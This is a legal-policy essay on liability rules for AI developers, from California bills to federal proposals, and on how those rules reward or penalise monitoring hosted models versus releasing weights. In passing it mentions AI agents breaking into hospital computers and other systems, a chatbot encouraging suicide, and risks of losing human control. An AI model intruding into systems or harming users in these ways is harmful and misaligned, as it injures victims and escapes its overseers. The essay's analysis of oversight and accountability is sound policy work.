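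Under AB 316, plaintiffs also still have to prove every part of their claim, including intent if the claim requires it, as fraud normally does.

The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that someone else caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The Senate then amended the bill on September 2 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained (California Legislature, 2025). The amendment answers the objection but also confirms that the ban is narrow.

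Another gap appears when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an agent that hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. No person chose that combination, and AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the autonomy defense. She proposes requiring a record of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a rule for dividing liability. One version of that rule would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Required records would also stop a developer from avoiding liability by keeping no logs.

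### A harder test for makers who let go

In 1984, the Supreme Court held that Sony wasn't liable for illegal copies people made with its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *Rewinding Sony*, Picker (2005) argued that this test didn't suit software that contacts its maker for updates. Sony couldn't change a recorder after selling it, but if Grokster's designers couldn't change their program, it was because they had chosen to give up control, and the Napster ruling had given them a reason to do so.

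Picker proposed a different test for each choice:

- A maker that gives up control faces a harder test, such as being liable if people mainly use the product to infringe. It probably also has to take sensible steps to prevent infringement when it designs the product.
- A maker that can still update its product gets the lenient Sony test, but has to keep changing the product to reduce infringement, perhaps whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

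He suggested treating a product that never contacts its maker as "recklessly isolated". He compared it to a virus, which nobody should build without being able to distribute the antidote.

The proposal would work well for hosted models if it were applied to AI harm in general. The chatbot developer would meet its continuing duty and pay only the $0.5 million for monitoring. The agent developer would fail that duty and pay $2 million, although it never gave up control.

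The weights developer might pass even the harder test, because most people use a general-purpose model for lawful work. Picker himself noticed a related weakness in tests based on a product's main use. Suppose a product creates $10 million of benefits and $100 of harm, and a $5 change would prevent the harm. The maker should make the change, but a test based on main use gives it no reason to, because the product passes either way. For AI, the law would have to rely mostly on the duty to take sensible steps before release. Alternatively, lawmakers could make a developer that gives up control pay for all the harm. The weights developer would then pay $2 million, and publishing would make sense only if it brought in more than $1.5 million a year.

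Computer scientists objected in the Grokster case that makers can't force people to install an update. Picker replied that software can have an expiry date, so that it eventually stops working for anyone who refuses the update. This works for a closed program but not for model weights, because whoever holds the weights can run them with other software that ignores the date. The proposal therefore penalizes developers for publishing weights, since they have no realistic way to publish them and keep control.

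Remote control also lets companies take features away from customers. Picker mentions an Apple update that stopped iPods from playing songs bought from a rival store. Courts could undo the incentive to keep control by demanding too much of makers that have it. After Napster lost, the trial judge ordered it to shut down until it could block every song that copyright owners had reported. Picker thinks courts shouldn't order shutdowns so quickly, because makers would learn that keeping control is dangerous. A chatbot developer would learn the same lesson if courts expected its monitoring to catch everyone who misused the chatbot.

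### Judging the decision to release

Under negligence law, courts can ask whether a developer was careless in creating and releasing a model, regardless of who controls it afterwards. In the worked example, the chatbot developer then pays $0.5 million. The agent developer and the weights developer each pay $2 million if courts find them careless. A weights developer whose release was reasonable, like the university laboratory, pays nothing.

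The duty Ramakrishnan proposes for cases where agents cause only financial loss could also cover serious emotional harm. He aims it at AI developers because a general duty not to enable fraud could get a programmer sued for teaching a teenager who later became a fraudster.

The closest precedent Ramakrishnan cites is a 2023 decision by New York's highest court. It let victims of a fraud sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible, even though they had lost only money. The bank knew or should have known that the employee was a particular risk. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even more closely connected to its agent than the bank was to its employee, because the developer made the agent. He would also let courts borrow from hacking law, so that a company could recover the cost of investigating a model's intrusion.

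Even with a suitable duty, victims may not be able to prove carelessness. Few people outside the leading companies understand how those companies train their models. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside experts used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the victim's family could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The jury could then find for the family, but it wouldn't have to. A model would malfunction if it did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety.

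Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. One version of this rule requires the defendant to have had "exclusive control" of whatever caused the injury, so it would not apply to a developer that has released its model's weights. Ramakrishnan prefers a version that depends on whether such accidents usually result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position. He thinks control is a poor way to tell careless AI developers from careful ones.

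Suppose the weights developer was careless, but victims can prove this in only a fifth of cases. It would then expect to pay $0.4 million, less than the chatbot developer spends on monitoring. If the malfunction doctrine let victims win half their cases, the weights developer would expect to pay $1 million and would do better to keep control. The agent developer would face the same change.

The main danger is that juries will treat every terrible result as proof of carelessness. If they wrongly blame the chatbot developer for two-fifths of the harm that gets past its monitoring, the developer's yearly cost rises from $0.5 million to $0.7 million. But the doctrine should still favor oversight, because a developer that monitors can show the jury what it did, unlike one that kept no records.

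The doctrine might not reach the hospital attack. Breaking into the hospital's computers would be a crime for a person, and it could count as a malfunction if an AI agent did it at its user's request. But the developer would say the stranger's changes caused the malfunction, and the family would still have to prove which model he used.

Ramakrishnan suggests another rule legislatures could consider for catastrophes. A developer would face extra damages if it hadn't used a safety precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. Its officers and directors could also be personally liable. If monitoring a hosted model counts as such a precaution, this rule could make publishing a comparable model very risky.

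### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil wants courts to go beyond negligence for especially dangerous AI. He would treat training or deploying advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer strictly liable for the resulting harm. He argues that under negligence, victims bear the risk that remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. If developers bore that risk, they would have more reason to look for new precautions and to ask whether to release a model at all.

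In the worked example, the chatbot developer would pay $1 million and the other two would pay $2 million each. All three would have a reason to monitor, if they could pay. But a developer with less than about $33 million would still save money by letting go.

Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem. Suppose the law requires every developer of such a model to carry $100 million of coverage, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. A developer with $30 million would pay a premium of $0.5 million if it monitored its model and $2 million if it didn't. Including the cost of monitoring, keeping control would cost $1 million and letting go would cost $2 million, regardless of the developer's own wealth.

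Insurers can easily see whether a developer has published its weights, but it is harder to see whether anyone reads its logs. The agent developer might promise to monitor, buy coverage for $0.5 million and then save another $0.5 million by breaking its promise. Compulsory insurance therefore does more to discourage publishing than to discourage neglect, unless insurers inspect developers' monitoring.

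Insurance doesn't solve the problem of tracing harm either, because insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay, not on how much harm occurs. If victims can trace a quarter of the harm from the weights developer's model and all of the harm from the chatbot developer's, the weights developer pays a premium of $0.5 million and the chatbot developer pays $1 million, so giving up control is still cheaper.

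Some disasters would also be too large for anyone to insure. Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. For example, a break-in might do $1 million of damage but have had a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. In a simplified version of his plan, the court could add $10 million, which is 1% of $1 billion. This would make developers take such risks into account before a disaster bankrupts them. But people are more likely to notice a near miss on a hosted system than on a private copy, so these damages could fall more heavily on developers that keep control.

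Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing bankruptcy over an accident it caused may take even bigger risks before the court orders it to pay, because only a very profitable success could save it. Full insurance would reduce this temptation, but punitive damages that the insurer doesn't cover could increase it.

His main objection to strict liability is that it can prevent releases that mostly benefit other people. The university laboratory, for example, wouldn't publish its model if it had to pay a $2 million premium. Weil's plan covers only especially dangerous AI, so it would probably spare most laboratories, and a government that valued the research could pay the premium for the others. But somebody would have to decide which models were dangerous enough, and uncertainty about where the line falls could discourage releases that the plan doesn't cover.

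### What SB 1047 shows about drafting

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, shows how easily a safety law can end up with a control test. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all copies "controlled by a developer". The duties to secure copies against misuse and to report dangerous incidents involving them also covered only copies the developer controlled. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had less to shut down, secure and report.

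This limit was hard to avoid. Requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy would have banned open release, since nobody can recall downloaded weights.

Several other duties also covered copies that the developer didn't control. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives", including unmodified copies and some altered ones, from creating unreasonable risks of catastrophe. It couldn't release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. Before release, it also had to take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model as far as reasonably possible. These duties applied while the developer could still choose not to release the model.

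The bill covered mass casualties and certain disasters costing at least $500 million, so the worked example's $100 million accident is too small to qualify. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, the chatbot developer would spend $5 million a year on monitoring. The agent developer and the weights developer would each expect to pay $20 million, plus possible penalties, if they had broken the duty of care. But if the release created only a reasonable risk, the weights developer would owe nothing under the bill and would also avoid most of the cost of maintaining a way to shut the model down.

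The bill's definition of a derivative may have undermined its treatment of altered copies. A fine-tuned copy, one that someone has trained further, counted as a derivative if the extra training used less than a certain amount of computing and cost more than $10 million. The drafters probably meant to cover cheaper changes too, but read literally, the definition left out a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $200. A court might still have held the developer responsible for a disaster involving such a copy, because the original model had arguably enabled it and the bill required testing for the risks of later changes. But the badly written definition would have given the developer a strong argument against being held responsible.

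The bill would also have required courts to disregard a company structure that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability unreasonably, if it stood in the way of recovering damages or penalties. And it would have barred a developer from making users take on the developer's liability in return for access to the model.

### The AI LEAD Act and other federal bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists no action since the bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

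The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would judge a model's defects "at the time of sale or distribution". Free downloads seem to count as distribution, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by giving a model away. The developer would be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous model, including harm from foreseeable misuse. Victims could recover financial losses, which would help the stranger the shopping agent defrauded. In some cases a court could infer a defect from the incident itself, much like in Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

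The bill wouldn't make a developer strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer authorized it or should reasonably have anticipated it before the model left its control. Because people are well known to remove safeguards from published models, the exemption for substantial modifications would give a developer that publishes its model's weights little protection.

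Control matters more in claims that a developer failed to warn of a danger. Victims have to show that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control". For published weights, that moment is presumably the day of release. A hosted model arguably never leaves its developer's control, so the developer may have to keep warning users about dangers it discovers later. This gives developers a small legal reason to publish weights instead of hosting the model.

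A larger weakness is the bill's focus on how a developer designed the model. Its definition of design includes training, testing and auditing but doesn't mention monitoring how customers use the model. If a model caused $2 million of expected harm without being defective, the agent developer would owe nothing under the bill for ignoring its logs. Victims would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

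The bill does more about developers that can't pay. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, victims could sue the deployer as if it were the developer. A business that used a free model from an untraceable laboratory would take on the laboratory's liability, so it might prefer to pay a solvent company for a hosted model. Suing the deployer doesn't help when the deployer is a criminal with no money. Foreign developers would also have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits.

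A similar Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially changed a product, or if it intentionally misused one contrary to the developer's warranty and that misuse caused the harm.

Several federal proposals followed the break-ins of 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a hearing on September 30, Hawley described a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

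Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A rule based on it doesn't directly reward giving up control, but it can reward a developer for not testing its agent, because the developer can then say it didn't know about the risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers, which would remove that advantage.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

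Senators were also negotiating a bill that would apply before any harm occurred. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could also block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That power would be most useful for models whose weights are going to be released, because the government could use it while the developer still had control. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which might include AB 316.

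### What each developer would pay

The table assumes that victims can trace the harm and that every developer can pay for it. For the AI LEAD Act, it also assumes that a defect caused the harm.

| Rule | Chatbot developer | Agent developer | Weights developer | Best remaining way to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 with ordinary negligence | $0.5m | $2m | $0 to $2m | Argue that the harm was unforeseeable or someone else's fault |
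| Picker's tests | $0.5m | $2m | $2m if it fails the harder test | Show that most uses are lawful |
| Negligence based on release | $0.5m | $2m | $2m if the release was careless | Show that the benefits justified the release |
| Strict liability | $1m | $2m | $2m | Be untraceable or, without insurance, unable to pay |
| AI LEAD Act | $1m | $2m | $2m | Show that the model wasn't defective |

When negligence works as intended, it discourages publishing more strongly than strict liability does. The weights developer pays $1.5 million more than the chatbot developer under negligence, but only $1 million more under strict liability. But negligence depends more on what victims can prove, and the developer usually has the evidence.

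### Fewer open models and more surveillance

All of these rules except AB 316 could make open release more expensive, and some useful models would never appear. Picker explains why a developer's own calculation can go wrong when other people build on its work. Call the benefits and harms of the original release B₁ and H₁, and those of later products B₂ and H₂. Society gains from the release if

B₁ + B₂ > H₁ + H₂

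A developer that has to pay for the harm its release does, and earns nothing from later products, will publish only if the release's benefits (B₁) exceed its harm (H₁). Suppose the release brings $1 million of benefits and $2 million of harm, and later products bring $4 million of benefits and $1 million of harm. Society would gain $2 million, but the developer would lose $1 million and wouldn't publish.

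A negligence standard reduces this problem, because courts can count benefits to other people when they decide whether a release was reasonable. Exempting smaller models also helps. SB 1047 initially covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or new versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to make, so very few university laboratories would have had to comply.

Fewer open models would also mean less outside research, which could weaken the liability rules. Victims need independent experts to explain what a developer did wrong. If researchers can study advanced models only with the developer's permission, fewer will be willing to testify against that developer. The malfunction doctrine would help victims who can't find an expert, but it can't replace research to find dangers before anyone is hurt.

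Compulsory insurance and frequent lawsuits would favor large companies. A $2 million premium is trivial for a company that takes in billions each quarter, but it could stop a startup from releasing anything. With fewer competitors, prices could rise, and more people would depend on the same few companies. Several Republicans at the September hearing also worried about falling behind China, Roll Call reports. American rules might lead American developers to publish less while Chinese models remained free to download. Making deployers liable in place of developers that can't be sued would offset the advantage this gives Chinese models among American businesses, but not among criminals or users abroad.

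More control also means more surveillance. A chatbot developer that could be liable for missing a threat has a reason to read more conversations and keep them longer. People who want privacy can now run a published model on their own computers, but they would have fewer models to choose from if fewer developers published theirs.

SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out computing power to record the identity, payment details and internet addresses of any customer using enough of it to train a very large model. The company would also have had to be able to shut down the computers it was renting to that customer. This could have restored some control over released models running on very large computer systems. Companies could have accepted a business's contact details instead of a particular person's information, which would have made the rule less intrusive.

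In the worked example, monitoring saves society $1 million a year, not counting users' loss of privacy. If users would pay $0.4 million a year to avoid being watched, monitoring is still worth $0.6 million. If they would pay more than $1 million, it does more harm than good. A court awarding damages for an accident wouldn't normally count this loss, so a developer could face pressure to monitor more than its users or society would want.

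## Rules that would protect developers who keep watch

Lawmakers could also leave liability where it is and stop plaintiffs from using a developer's monitoring, tests and repairs against it.

Ramakrishnan explains why a developer might prefer not to investigate its own model. If its tests show that the model encourages suicidal users, a victim's lawyer can use them to argue that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test their products and disclose the results. AI regulation is much weaker, even though the public depends on AI developers to discover new dangers because they have most of the expertise and information.

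Test records can also help a developer in court. When OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit, it cited its pre-release testing as proof of reasonable care. But developers that expect bad results have the most reason not to test, even though their models probably need it most.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law can fix this. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and to give independent people the power to check their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that such regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

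### Monitoring and the harm it misses

The simplest protection is a rule that voluntary monitoring doesn't by itself give a developer control over its users or create a duty to protect other people. Section 230, Article 7 of the Digital Services Act and the 1996 exemption for lenders do something similar in other fields. AI developers have some reason to want such a rule, because under American tort law someone who volunteers to protect others may have to do it carefully, especially if those people rely on the help. A developer could worry that once it starts looking for threats, it will be liable for the ones it misses.

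Suppose a man tells the developer's chatbot that he is going to shoot people at his office. The developer's software flags the conversation as a threat, nobody at the company reads the flag, and the man carries out the attack.

If the law shields only the act of monitoring, the victims can't argue that the developer owed them a duty because it ran monitoring software. They can still argue that any company with a popular chatbot should act on a threat of murder, and they can show the jury the software's flag. If the law instead shields the developer from liability for harm that its monitoring fails to prevent, the victims lose, even though the software had identified the attacker.

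The second shield also encourages minimal monitoring. Suppose the developer in the worked example could buy a crude filter for $10,000 a year that checks for a few words and reduces the expected harm from $2 million to only $1.9 million. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay each year, assuming that a court applying negligence law would find it careless whether it used the crude filter or did no monitoring.

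| Rule | Real monitoring | Crude filter | No monitoring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only developers that monitor are liable | $1m | $1.91m | $0 | No monitoring |
| Monitoring creates no duty, and neither does anything else | $0.5m | $0.01m | $0 | No monitoring |
| Monitoring creates no duty, but negligence law still applies | $0.5m | $1.91m | $2m | Real monitoring |
| Monitoring removes liability for the harm it misses | $0.5m | $0.01m | $2m | Crude filter |

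A rule that protects developers from liability for monitoring works only if they also have a separate duty to take care, which Section 230 and the lender exemption don't impose.

A compromise would protect the developer from liability when its software misses a threat, but not when staff ignore a flag. The developer could then gain protection by setting the software to flag less. If the software raises 1,000 flags a day and the staff can read only 100, making it less sensitive would protect the developer from liability for the other 900 without making anyone safer. To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether the software was reasonably sensitive, which is an ordinary negligence question.

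The rule does not help a developer that has released its model's weights, because that developer has no monitoring to protect. This is useful because the rule reduces the burden of keeping control without changing the burden of giving it up. A company that hosts someone else's released model could also benefit.

### Later fixes and earlier tests

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already protects some improvements. If a shop repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, she can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Victims also can't use later changes to prove that a product or its warnings were defective. The Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, so the families generally can't use the stronger safeguards OpenAI has adopted since the attack to prove that it was careless before.

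However, if the company disputes that it had control or that a precaution was feasible, victims can use a later fix to prove it. A developer that claims it couldn't have stopped an attack, then adds a way to stop the next one, has given victims evidence of control. The trial judge in the Napster case drew a similar conclusion from Napster's improved methods of blocking users.

Congress could remove this exception for AI developers, but a developer could then tell the jury that it had no control and exclude the proof that it did. The existing rule is probably better, because a developer can usually keep the fix out of evidence by admitting that it could have intervened. State rules differ. California's highest court decided in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, so the Raines may be able to use later safeguards to support some of their claims.

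Rule 407 may not lead to many more repairs. A company that leaves a known danger in place risks another accident and a worse lawsuit, so it has good reason to fix the danger even without the rule.

The rule doesn't cover tests that a developer ran before the harm, which are what Ramakrishnan worries about most. Courts also often admit a company's investigation of an accident as evidence, because finding out what went wrong isn't a repair.

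Extending the rule to tests would be risky. Suppose the weights developer tested its model before release, found that it could shut down a hospital's computers, and released the weights anyway. If the family couldn't use that test, they would lose their best evidence that the release was careless. The extended rule would cover hosted models too, but victims of a hosted model might still have its logs as evidence.

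A narrower rule could let victims use a developer's test results to prove negligence but not to seek punitive damages, unless the developer hid or ignored the results. This would reduce the penalty for testing while still letting victims recover their losses. But Ramakrishnan warns that compensation alone can be too small to make companies careful, so even this rule could weaken deterrence.

### Privileges for internal audits

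An audit privilege goes further than Rule 407, because it lets a company refuse to hand over its audit. Oregon created one for environmental audits in 1993, and many other states followed. These laws generally protect a company's report on its own compliance, but not the underlying facts or the records it has to keep anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the secrecy, and under a 1995 policy it instead reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

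The evidence for audit privileges is weak. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers for *State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies* (1998) and found little sign that the state laws led companies to audit more. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the federal policy and found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor. These violations more often involved missing reports, and less often involved emissions, than those the agency found itself. Companies may have stayed quiet about serious violations, or they may have had few to report.

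A privilege might matter more for AI developers than for factories. Factories had a reason to audit themselves even without one, because inspectors could find their violations. AI developers rarely face inspections, so lawsuits may have more influence on whether they investigate.

But AI victims depend more on companies' internal records. Several families suing OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and a broad privilege could let the company withhold the documents that would prove or disprove this. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the flagged messages would count as underlying facts, but OpenAI might be able to withhold a later report on why nobody called the police.

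A privilege for safety tests could most benefit developers that release weights, because their tests may be almost the only evidence against them. If hiding the tests cut victims' chance of proving a careless release from half to a fifth, it would reverse the effect of the malfunction doctrine in the earlier example, and a law meant to encourage safety testing would again make it cheaper to give up control.

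A privilege could also discourage publication, because a company usually can't keep a document confidential in court after publishing it. The outside assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI now allow are useful partly because other people can read them.

Aviation law has a better rule. American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but victims can use the facts that investigators collect. A similar rule for AI could require developers to give their findings to a public investigator, and courts could exclude only the investigator's conclusions. The rule could cover tests of a released model as well as logs from a hosted one.

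### Protection for meeting an outside standard

Another approach gives a developer legal protection if it meets a standard that someone else checks. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the carrot. In principle, a company that doesn't fear lawsuits can be open about its practices, so others can find problems before they cause harm.

California came close to trying this with SB 813. The original bill resembled the safe harbor Ball had proposed. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and if a certified model injured someone, certification would have been a complete defense except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

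The committee's staff gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the taxi company nor the developer. Companies that used certified models would also have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers would compete for customers, which could lead them to lower their standards.

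The bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which victims could challenge with evidence. Companies using the model would have lost their protection. The bill then stalled in May 2025 and returned in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The liability protection seems to have been removed by then, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list it among the bill's provisions. The trade group TechNet complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives" for companies to take part.

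Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office says it takes effect on January 1. The state has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verifiers, but no developer has to use one. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an approved kind of audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm the audited model caused. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, will require people who conduct certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029.

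An audit may therefore help a careful developer persuade a jury, but it can't automatically protect a careless one. The law also doesn't keep an audit's findings out of court, so a developer that fears those findings can still skip the audit. A developer that plans to release weights can have its model audited first, but the audit may be of little use in judging a copy whose safeguards someone has removed.

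The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Lummis, offers much stronger protection in a narrower area. It would make developers immune from lawsuits over AI errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish:

- a description of the model's training data, test results, limits and safeguards
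- its instructions to the model, including the system prompt
- clear guidance for professionals on the model's known failures and suitable uses

A developer could remove trade secrets from its published instructions only if the secrets were unrelated to safety. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

But a careless developer could still qualify for protection. The bill's definition of an error includes a misleading answer that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, and negligence law is meant to prevent foreseeable harm. If all the accidents in the worked example happened while doctors were using the model, a developer that met the bill's conditions would pay nothing for them whether or not it monitored. It would save $0.5 million a year by not monitoring, unless a court found that reckless.

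Patients could still sue their doctors, so a hospital that expected to pay for the model's mistakes might pay extra for a monitored model. The immunity would therefore do less damage here than if the victims were strangers.

Nothing in the bill limits the immunity to hosted models, so a developer could release its model's weights with the required documents and qualify. The bill may even slightly favor releasing the weights. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it "discovers" a serious new kind of failure, and it loses its immunity for harm that a late update causes. A developer that reads its logs will discover more failures than one that ignores its logs or has no logs.

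According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee after Lummis introduced it in June 2025 and was still there. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will expire on January 3 unless it passes.

Haykel also describes funds that compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. Such a fund could help people hurt by a released model even if nobody could identify which model it was. A developer's records would also matter less, because no one would need to prove carelessness. But if every developer paid the same amount into the fund, none would save money by monitoring.

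### Duties to investigate and report

All these protections still let the developer choose not to look for problems. A legal duty to monitor, test or report removes that choice, and it can work even if the results later help a plaintiff.

In the earlier example about evidence, a developer under strict liability saved $0.5 million a year by not monitoring. An expected fine above that amount would reverse its choice. If a regulator caught half the developers that broke the rule, the fine would have to exceed $1 million a year.

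Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead require extra damages when a developer harms someone and hasn't investigated or disclosed the problem, or hasn't hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire evaluators. In the same example, the extra damages would have to exceed the victims' losses for the developer to choose to monitor. Only developers that victims could successfully sue would pay them, and a developer that doesn't investigate is harder to sue.

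SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, already imposes some duties of this kind. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the law also creates a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties.

A developer must report a critical incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Once it has done so, it has no reason to hide the same information in a lawsuit. But a developer that doesn't monitor its model may discover nothing to report. Reports from the public and whistleblowers partly fill this gap. Lawmakers could fill more of it by extending the requirement to incidents a developer should have discovered, though a developer couldn't reasonably discover what happens on a stranger's private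 copy of its model.

Some developers now support stricter rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to airplanes. He proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and publish their own reviews. According to Xinhua, OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Both companies earn most of their money from hosted models, so such rules might burden them less than competitors that publish weights.

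Outside evaluators need enough independence to report bad news. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to approve a model, but a verifier might still be lenient with a company that it hopes will hire it again. Public funding would reduce that pressure.

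The right duty also depends on how a developer releases its model. If the law required monitoring only for hosted models, developers could avoid the expense by publishing the weights. Testing before release would have to cover both hosted and open-weight models, and the government would need to be able to block the weights' release before anyone downloaded them.
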